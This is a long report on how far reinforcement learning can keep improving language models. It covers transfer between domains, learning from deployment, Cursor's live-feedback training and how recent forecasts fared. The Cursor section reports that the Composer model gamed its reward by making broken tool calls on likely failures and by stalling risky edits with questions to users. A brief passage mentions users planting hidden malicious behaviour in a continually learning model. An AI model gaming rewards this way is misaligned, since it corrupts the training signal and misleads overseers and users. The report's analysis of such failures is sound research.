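Both outcomes fit their account, in which RL shifts a model towards strategies that succeed in training. The model can then solve more problems if the right strategy used to be rare, but fewer if training suppresses a strategy needed for other problems.

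A little outside help can also raise the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Standard RL lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Adding a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, then continuing RL, raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models after three rounds. A leading developer may have no stronger model to copy from, but it can pay experts to write solutions.

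These results make it unlikely that the base model's pass@k is a hard ceiling for RL. They also suggest that running RL for longer on a fixed set of math problems mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. The exceptions came from partial credit, well-chosen stepping stones, worked solutions, or problems designed so that the old approach would fail, all of which require extra work on the tasks. These experiments all used small models.

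### Amodei's analogy and Sutton's objection

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said he expects broad RL training to produce skills that generalise, and he compared RL with the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. He recalled that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, largely fan fiction, and that getting better at that text did little to help it with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. For instance, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, although nobody had trained it to do so.

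Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says developers build environments to get enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill.

Patel put an objection to him, paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though Patel said he wasn't sure Sutton would put it that way. The objection was that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and purpose-built environments to use Excel or a web browser. On this view, the need to build in such skills suggests that the training method lacks something basic and that developers are scaling the wrong thing.

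Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words, far more than any person sees. But he said this applies to pretraining as much as to RL, and guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He likened training to something between human evolution and human learning, and noted that a trained model adapts quickly to new information it is given. Patel then asked why companies work so hard on environments for particular programs such as Slack if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei returned to GPT-2 and said the purpose was generalisation.

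The objection is about efficiency, and an inefficient method can still work if someone pays for enough environments. It matters for how long RL scaling can last mainly because it implies that spending will keep growing with every new skill, whereas Amodei's analogy implies that each new skill will cost less once training is broad enough. GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent, though, because it was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the variety of its training data may not explain all of the improvement.

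### What transfers in experiments

Most public experiments train a model on one domain and test it on others. Amodei's account implies that such narrow training should transfer poorly, so poor results don't refute it. They do show what developers can expect before they train on a wider variety of tasks.

Skills transfer best to close variants of the training tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, then tested it on harder and different versions.

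| Test | Programs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | Under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| A new kind of motion that needs a different approach | Near zero |

The success with combined skills is encouraging, because the model had almost never solved such problems before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code than in mathematics, because a model can join two pieces of a program without inventing a new method.

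Transfer between domains is much less reliable. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the same models before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a mathematics model gained 5.1 points on mathematics and 1.7 on everything else.

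Because those 18 models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that rely on knowledge, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but helped little with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge problems also improved performance on mathematics and code. These results held when the researchers changed the algorithm, trained for longer, or used a different starting model.

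In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic puzzles scored about 97% on the logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science scored about 30%. The order of training also mattered. Compared with training on science alone, adding mathematics afterward lowered the science score by 12.9 points, while adding it first raised the score by 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues found that mathematics training improved results on unseen mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, but barely improved code or science and made their larger models worse at logic puzzles.

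It is hard to predict even whether training in one domain will help or hurt performance in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle solving but often hurt coding, which conflicts with the mutual benefit that Hu and colleagues saw. The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

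*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) looked for the cause by comparing the directions in which different domains' tasks push the model's parameters at each training step. The comparison uses the cosine, which is 1 if two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For nearly every pair of domains, it stayed between about −0.15 and 0.15, so training on one domain has little direct effect on most others. Questions about tables were a partial exception, with some useful overlap with logic, science and simulation. The paper suggests that mathematics and code differ from other domains because base models have already seen so much of both that RL only sharpens an existing skill. If so, the two domains with the most public RL research may be poor guides to transfer in general.

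Evidence on broad training is scarcer, and it partly supports Amodei. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on tasks with images, found that skills transferred from broad training sets, while narrow ones did harm. Training on logic raised scores on cognition tasks by 11.0 points, but training on cognition raised logic scores by only 5.8. Training on geometry lowered scores on step-by-step algorithmic tasks by 1.1 points, perhaps because it taught the model to read off an answer instead of working it out.

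However, the same study found weaker and more fragile transfer in games that take many turns, which matters because developers increasingly want agents that carry out long sequences of actions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Agents trained on simulated science experiments ranked first or joint first in all three unfamiliar settings: household tasks, online shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. Agents trained on household tasks came second or last. A developer can therefore save money by finding the environments that transfer best, but it can't pick them by how similar the tasks look. In one comparison, the box-pushing puzzle prepared agents for household tasks better than online shopping did.

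In these experiments, training on one skill improved performance on similar tasks, sometimes improved it on distant ones, and occasionally made it worse on others. Developers therefore probably need far fewer than one environment per skill, but far more than a handful. None of the studies comes close to the scale or variety of training at a leading company, so they can't rule out the jump in generalisation that Amodei expects.

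### Tasks without checkable answers

The hardest kind of transfer is to work that no program can score. Amodei told Patel that coding is on a reliable path because a computer can check the result. He was slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel took this caution as a sign that the models don't generalise well, since people get good at things without a clear score. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable tasks, but he gave no data and allowed that this transfer might remain incomplete.

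Public experiments provide little direct evidence on whether skills learned in mathematics and code transfer to work that lacks a correct answer. Hu and colleagues' tests in law, finance and medicine come closest, because those subjects need judgement and loosely structured reasoning. Gains from mathematics and code didn't carry over to them. But the tests still have answer keys, so they show weak transfer to another style of reasoning, which isn't quite the same as weak transfer to work without a correct answer.

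Results look better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on jobs such as preparing a tax return or designing slides. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. This shows that models can do well on work that no program can mark. It doesn't show that the skill came from mathematics or code, because developers also train models directly on office work. Experts write the tasks and marking schemes for this training, and some of the material comes from real use of the developers' products.

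SemiAnalysis also reported growing spending on training data for photography, music and design. If skills from code transferred well to these fields, developers would have less reason to pay for this data. Amodei could answer that they are buying variety that will make later skills easier for models to learn. His case would be stronger if each new field took fewer new tasks than the last to reach a given standard, but no developer has published those numbers.

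## Learning from deployment as a further source of gains

After releasing a model, developers usually leave its parameters unchanged until the next version. Some researchers propose letting the model keep learning from the work people give it. Users would then supply many of the training tasks that developers now build or buy, and the model would already have attempted each one in responding to the user.

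This is a form of continual learning, which *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* defines as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. A deployed model can do this in three ways.

Periodic training on logged use means saving users' sessions and training on them weeks or months later. A developer can see from the logs what people want done and turn those tasks into RL environments. But the saved attempts came from an older version of the model, so they are less useful for training the current one, and generating new attempts takes more compute. Logged use therefore eases the shortage of tasks more than the shortage of compute.

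Live-feedback training updates the model every few hours based on how people reacted to its latest work. This eases both shortages because the attempts are new and customers have already paid for them.

A model can also adapt while its parameters stay fixed. During a long task it can use everything it has read so far, and between tasks it can save notes to read later. Adapting this way takes no training compute, so it can continue when RL growth slows, but it makes each use of the model more expensive. It is the usual method today. Pathways AI describes products that store large collections of text files and insert them when they seem relevant, which often works badly. For example, Claude may use its memory to end an answer about fruit flies with a remark about the user's job search.

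### How far user attempts stretch RL compute

Generating attempts takes a quarter of RL's FLOP. If customers have already paid for the attempts, the developer pays only for the learning, so the same RL budget covers 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as many attempts. The saving in chips is larger. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 84% of the chips generated attempts. If all the chips updated the model instead, they would process about 6.3 times as many attempts.

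With total compute growing fourfold a year, these one-time savings are worth between two and a half months of growth (measured in FLOP) and 16 months (measured in chips). Learning from each token still takes training compute, so even unlimited user data would not let RL outgrow total compute for long. The extra data would, however, let the developer choose the most useful attempts from a larger pool.

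The supply of tasks grows with the number of users, and people tend to hand over harder work as models improve. But a model learns little from the many requests for things it already does well.

User feedback is also much less reliable than a software test. A user normally sees one answer to a request, so the developer can't compare 16 attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek did. A good reaction may just mean that the request was easy. Suppose a share q of reactions has nothing to do with the quality of the work. The average difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one then shrinks to 1 − q of its true size, and detecting it takes about

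1 ÷ (1 − q)²

times as many examples. If half the reactions are irrelevant, the developer needs four times as many. If nine-tenths are, it needs a hundred times as many.

Some of the data will be unavailable for training. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects companies to resist depending on a model that has learned their business. He thinks developers will offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. He also warns that users could plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all its users.

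Frequent updates can also damage a model's existing skills. *When Domains Interact* found that later mathematics training damaged science skills. A developer that updates its model daily has to check for such losses each time.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for this kind of learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Richard Sutton is the RL pioneer whose views Patel paraphrased to Amodei. They argue that imitating people can make a model competent at many things, but that developers are running out of good human data, which also can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Artificial data produced by a fixed method soon becomes too easy for a stronger model, but data from the model's own actions can keep improving as the model does.

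Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more using a proof-checking program. Because this was ordinary RL with a verifiable reward, it supports learning by trial and error but provides little evidence about learning from users.

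Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn over months or years, act directly on computers and instruments, and reason in ways that people don't. They also want rewards to come from the results of an agent's actions. An expert who grades a plan before anyone tries it will mark down a strategy that looks wrong but works, which limits the model to what experts already recognise as good. A developer could instead score a health assistant by its user's sleep and resting heart rate, or a language tutor by its student's exam results. A second neural network would combine several measurements to suit the user's goal, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. This is meant to stop the agent from maximising one number and ignoring everything else.

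Learning from deployment could extend RL to work that no program can grade today. But real results arrive slowly and have many causes. A student tutored by a model may take the exam months after the lesson, and may pass because of a good teacher at school. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes as long as the events being observed, citing drug trials. They believe current technology, with the right algorithms, is enough to build agents that learn this way, but they report no experiment in which a language model kept improving through use.

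### Whether models need to learn on the job

Patel considers the lack of such learning the main gap in current AI. He argued this in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), after spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. The models were mediocre at tasks such as choosing clips, and he couldn't help them improve the way his human editors had.

In the essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, he compares relying on stored notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. Each student plays until the first mistake, then leaves, and the next has to play from written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions get. He had seen something similar with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which would undo a hard-won optimisation because its summary of the session left out the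 reason for it.

Patel (2025) applied the argument to RL in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, much as he later did when paraphrasing Sutton. He wrote that if developers are close to a model that learns as people do, then training on verifiable outcomes is "doomed". This overlooks that a model may need a lot of RL before anyone will give it work worth learning from.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that models and people differ only in degree. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much like an RL update, while models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP equals more than 3,000 lifetimes. If models learned as much as people do from the same compute and experience, runs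 of that size would already produce vastly superhuman systems.

Greenblatt expects developers to make up for this inefficiency with more compute, more environments and far more data than any person sees, since what a model learns once benefits every copy. He also thought that fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks.

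Amodei gave a different answer when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said that pretraining and RL give a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that it can learn the rest from its context, the text it can consider at one time. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this training and context together "may just be enough" for AI to match the best human experts, and would at least get it most of the way there. He said Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the code.

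Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, since most of what they need to know is written down in the code. Amodei's evidence shows that reading can replace experience where a written record exists. It doesn't rebut Patel's objection, because his examples are about taste and preferences that nobody has recorded.

They also disagreed about how far contexts can grow. Patel asked about contexts of 10 million or 100 million tokens, enough for six months at work, and said that people see models get worse when contexts become very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said that models may degrade when developers train them on shorter contexts than they later serve. Patel wondered whether training on longer contexts would leave a developer with fewer attempts for the same compute. It would, because an attempt ten times as long takes at least ten times as much compute.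 Using longer contexts instead of updating the parameters, as Amodei proposed, may therefore exhaust the room for scaling RL sooner.

Amodei said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about it as a future development.

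Even if a method worked, giving each user a personal model might be too expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once with the same parameters. A version adapted to one person could need over a hundred times as much compute for each answer. Large companies could make enough requests to run their own versions efficiently, but most people would have to rely on notes or on updates shared with everyone.

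### Cursor's training on live feedback

Cursor, whose RL compute probably exceeds its base model's pretraining compute, has described its use of live feedback in some detail. It started with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

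0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main change was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

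Acceptance is also a crude measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It can therefore count a good suggestion as rejected when a programmer stops to check it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

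In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated environments, which imitate a computer well but a human user badly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how live feedback fills that gap. The editor records users' reactions, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. It adjusts all of the model's parameters, tests the new version for losses of skill, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users:

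| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The largest improvement was in speed, and the others were small for the amount of data involved. R1-Zero's whole run produced about 27 billion tokens, if its 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens each. At 5 billion tokens per cycle, Cursor would collect as many in a little over a day, although some of those would be text the model read rather than wrote. R1-Zero had more room to improve because it started with no RL, but the comparison still suggests that Cursor is short of clear feedback rather than data.

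Composer also found ways to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

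Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because users who don't get what they want will complain. Complaints catch faults that people notice quickly, but code with a security hole that nobody finds for months would still get a good score at first.

Learning from deployment also gets harder as tasks get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as agents work independently for longer. If a task took a week, Cursor would release more than 30 new versions before the user judged the result. It would have to update less often or learn from the work of a much older version, which makes training harder. Live feedback therefore suits short tasks best, but developers increasingly want to improve models at long ones.

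### Whether the gains keep growing with use

Patel predicts that continual learning will favour whoever is ahead, because the best model attracts more users and harder work, and the feedback makes it better still. Developers would then have a reason to release models sooner. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. Under continual learning, it would have lost four months of learning by waiting. But he doesn't expect one company to pull far ahead at once. In his December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that early, partial versions would come first, with human-level continual learning perhaps another 5 to 10 years off.

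Deployment can prolong fast gains in this way only if a model keeps improving as feedback accumulates, and Cursor's results don't establish that. The figures for Tab and Composer each compare an older version with a newer one, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates or how much feedback produced the gains. A 2.28% improvement could be one in a long series of gains, or it could come from correcting the mismatch between simulated and real users, after which further feedback would add little. Cursor also charts Composer's training score over successive versions, but a model can raise that score by gaming the reward as well as by doing better work.

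Cursor still relies heavily on conventional RL. When it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the improvement to larger-scale training, more advanced environments and new learning methods (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*). Live feedback may have contributed, but the company was still paying for simulated tasks and the compute to train on them.

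## How the forecasts of 2024 to 2026 have fared

By late November 2026, forecasters had nearly two years of new models to check their predictions against. Some predictions were about how much compute developers would use for RL and when it would match pretraining compute. Others were about how fast models would improve. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other, so it makes sense to score them separately. Predictions about improvement are easier to check, because outsiders can test a released model but can't see how the developer trained it.

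### How fast models improved

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year. A similar line for models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year. Epoch AI later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, close to the extended reasoning line.

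| Released | Record-setting model | ECI | Epoch AI's line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 |

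The record rose 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, and another 12 in the nine months to September 2026, so progress, if anything, sped up slightly. But it was uneven. No model beat Claude Fable 5 for twelve weeks, and by late August the record was 2.5 points below the line. A forecaster who checked then could have announced a slowdown, which Astra reversed a week later.

METR's time horizons also rose quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

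Benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks are easier to interpret than a combined index, but models now score close to the maximum on the older ones. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6%. Scores are further from the maximum on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, which tests scientific work on a command line. OpenAI lists 21.4% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, 30.0% for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and 64.6% for Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than Astra, or about 74%, at less than a third of the cost. These figures cover only five months and all come from OpenAI, but they show no slowdown.

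The latest release also did better on Artificial Analysis's index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports 62 points for GPT-6.2 Astra at $4.00 per task, compared with about 57 points at $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. These scores come from version 5.0.1 of the index and can't be compared with scores from other versions, such as the 61.2 that GPT-6 Astra had in the version OpenAI quoted at Astra's launch.

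### The compute forecasts

Ege Erdil made the earliest of the Epoch AI forecasts around late February 2025, in *AI progress is about to speed up*.

| Forecast | Made | What would settle it | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: companies are working to raise RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars | January 2025 | The cost of individual RL runs | Hundreds of millions: probably reached. Billions: unknown |
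| Erdil: the new models of 2025 use over 10 times GPT-4's compute, and perhaps 100 times more for reasoning RL | February 2025 | Training compute of the 2025 flagships | Right for xAI's total, doubtful for GPT-5's, unknown for RL |
| Josh You: RL compute probably reaches the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 | May 2025 | RL's share at several leading companies | Probably right for xAI in chip-hours, plausible for OpenAI, doubtful for Google |
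| Ord: developers can afford about two more tenfold increases in RL | February 2026 | RL compute of later models | Not testable without disclosures |

Amodei's forecast has no deadline, and none of the leading companies has published the cost of a recent RL run, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, the cloud price Epoch AI uses, a month on xAI's 200,000 chips costs about $290 million. If xAI used as many chip-hours for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining, its RL spending almost certainly reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

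Estimates from SemiAnalysis in January 2026 give some reason to doubt that every leading company has caught up. SemiAnalysis believes Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that Google used more for Gemini 3 but still little compared with other companies. It puts the share for Alibaba's Qwen models at about 5%. If these outside estimates are right, Josh You's date may fit the companies that pushed RL hardest, but not the whole industry.

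### The progress forecasts

| Forecast | Made | What would settle it | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil: more progress in the rest of 2025 than in the two years since GPT-4 | February 2025 | Gains on a broad index | Faster pace, but a smaller total |
| Erdil: 90% on SWE-bench Verified and 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | February 2025 | Best scores that December | Almost certainly missed both |
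| Barnett: a 3 in 5 chance that AI beats top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027 | Early 2025 | Success on arbitrary statements, with 30 days for each | Not yet due |
| Josh You: progress "may" slow after catch-up | May 2025 | The pace after a known catch-up date | No slowdown visible, but the catch-up date is unknown |
| Nesov: the boost from RL ends at catch-up, with time horizons less than a year ahead of the old trend | 2025 | METR's time horizons | The lead is probably larger already; METR can't yet measure whether the boost has ended |
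| Ord: one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, later "another jump or two", from cheap RL scaling | October and November 2025 | Gains from RL alone | Not testable |
| SemiAnalysis: "even more rapid" progress now that OpenAI can scale pretraining again | January 2026 | The pace in 2026 compared with 2025 | Slightly faster, within the margin of error |
| Ord: "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 | February 2026 | The same comparison | No sign of it by September |
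| Ord: "appreciable slowing in 2027+" | February 2026 | The pace from 2027 | Not yet due |

Erdil's forecast relied mainly on total training compute and only partly on RL. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every five months, so a tenfold increase in compute was equivalent to about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months of algorithmic progress still to come in 2025 brought the total to 27 months.

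He correctly predicted a speed-up on the ECI but overestimated its size. The record rose 16.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which still held it when he wrote. It rose another 12.4 points by the end of 2025. That was nearly twice the earlier monthly pace, but less than the 19 points that 27 months at the earlier pace would have added. The speed-up had also started before he made the prediction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's time horizons.

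His benchmark forecasts were too high. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the best SWE-bench Verified score in Microsoft AI's comparison, at 80.8%. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 scored about 27% at its low reasoning setting in December 2025. More thinking would have raised that score, but in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a tenfold larger token budget added only 12 points on average.

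His forecast for base models was more accurate. He expected OpenAI's next one to improve on GPT-4o about as much as Grok 3 had improved on Grok 2. GPT-4.5, released soon afterwards, scores 8.8 ECI points above GPT-4o, and Grok 3 scores 8.3 above Grok 2. He also expected models to keep struggling with long tasks, but METR's time horizon then grew fivefold in nine months.

Other observers found 2025 less remarkable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) reports no "atypically fast progress" that year. This judgement was reasonable when GPT-5 came out, because the ECI had risen only 7.3 points between o1 and GPT-5, or 11.5 a year. A faster run of releases followed that autumn. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* says RL and reasoning models probably put 2025 somewhat above trend, but were not a massive break like the arrival of large-scale deep learning.

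Barnett's forecast still has more than a year to run. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is a good sign for the forecast, and so is some of the model's research. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. But Barnett's test requires an AI to work alone on arbitrary statements, and success on selected problems doesn't show that Astra can do this.

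METR's figures suggest that Nesov's estimate of a lead of less than a year was too low. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sixteen hours for Mythos Preview, which is four doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken 28 months. Developers did it in about 13, which puts the time horizon at least 15 months ahead of the old trend. But this result depends heavily on one measurement at the limit of METR's tasks. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were eight hours, the lead would be eight months, consistent with Nesov's estimate.

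The slowdown Ord predicted for 2026 hasn't appeared in the ECI, which rose at about 16 points a year between December 2025 and September 2026. But he mainly predicted that progress would cost more, and the ECI doesn't measure cost. Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra then scored higher than Astra at about a third less cost. So costs show little sign of the slowdown either.

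### Why continued progress does not refute the catch-up view

Josh You wrote only that progress "may" slow. Catch-up also may not have happened before developers trained the models in the ECI series. His method gives a catch-up date of about October 2026, after Astra's release, when used with DeepSeek's later disclosures and RL compute growing tenfold every four months.

Releases also lag behind training. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it to the public, and Axios reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety testing. A slowdown that starts in training today might not show in public scores until next year.

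Even if catch-up came earlier, the slowdown could be too small to see. Suppose it came at the start of 2026, that growth in RL compute then fell to a fifth of its earlier rate, and that everything else continued as before. The ECI record would then have risen as follows:

| Share of progress from growth in RL compute | Pace after catch-up (points a year) | Expected record on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
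| All | 2.8 | 157.7 |
| Half | 8.5 | 161.5 |
| A quarter | 11.3 | 163.4 |
| None | 14.2 | 165.3 |

Astra scored 167. Epoch AI expects nine in ten new record-setters to score between 3.3 points below its line and 5.5 points above it. With that margin, Astra's score falls outside the range for the first row, at the very edge of the range for the second, and inside the ranges for the other two. This is evidence against an early catch-up combined with progress that came entirely from RL compute, but it doesn't rule out a catch-up that cut the pace by a fifth.

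The assumption that everything else continued as before is also doubtful. If OpenAI scaled up pretraining just as growth in RL compute slowed, the gains from pretraining could have hidden any slowdown in gains from RL.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about training GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI attributes Astra to pretraining, RL and alignment work but hasn't said how much each contributed. Axios reports that the largest training run in OpenAI's history used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, and that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, how much compute it used or how that compute was split between pretraining and RL. The run could have been the largest because of a bigger base model, a longer RL stage or both.

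OpenAI's benchmark results suggest that targeted training mattered. OpenAI says in its launch post that it trained the model specifically for professional environments. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.84 on a test of reading sheet music, up from 0.19. It gained much less on several other tests that still had plenty of room for improvement. Its score rose from 47.4% to 49.3% on MedChemBench, a medicinal chemistry test, and from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software test. A better base model alone would probably have produced more even gains. But the uneven gains are weak evidence that RL was responsible, because a developer can also target a skill through its choice of pretraining data.

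Some of Astra's highest scores also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using its own system for managing what the model remembers. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used its own standard software with the same model and reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

### How much of the gain came from RL

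Reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, while earlier models gained 6. RL may not account for all of the 8-point difference, because reasoning models also wrote longer answers and often had better base models. Something other than RL may also have started the acceleration, since Epoch AI dates it to five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That date is estimated from so few records that it could be off by several months. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, looked for breaks in the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. It found one in the ECI and in some of the other measures when reasoning models arrived.

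A better comparison keeps the base model fixed. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base as V3 and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI and V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point difference comes from RL, other post-training and longer answers together.

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI kept GPT-4o's base model through the GPT-5 series, and it credits the gains over that period to post-training and RL compute "alone". If that's right, RL would have been very productive, because GPT-5 scores 21 ECI points above the first GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the models share a base.

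The same article also says that the large amounts of data OpenAI bought played a key part in its post-training. OpenAI also fed data from its various training programmes back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. That would have changed the model before RL began, so even on this account the gains came from better tasks and further training on text as well as from RL compute.

Google's models suggest the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro set an ECI record in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro set another in November. If SemiAnalysis is right that Google used little compute for post-training, a company could lead the field through pretraining and a small amount of RL. SemiAnalysis's accounts of OpenAI and Google suggest that the two companies reached similar capability levels by different methods. If so, no single figure for RL's contribution would apply to both.

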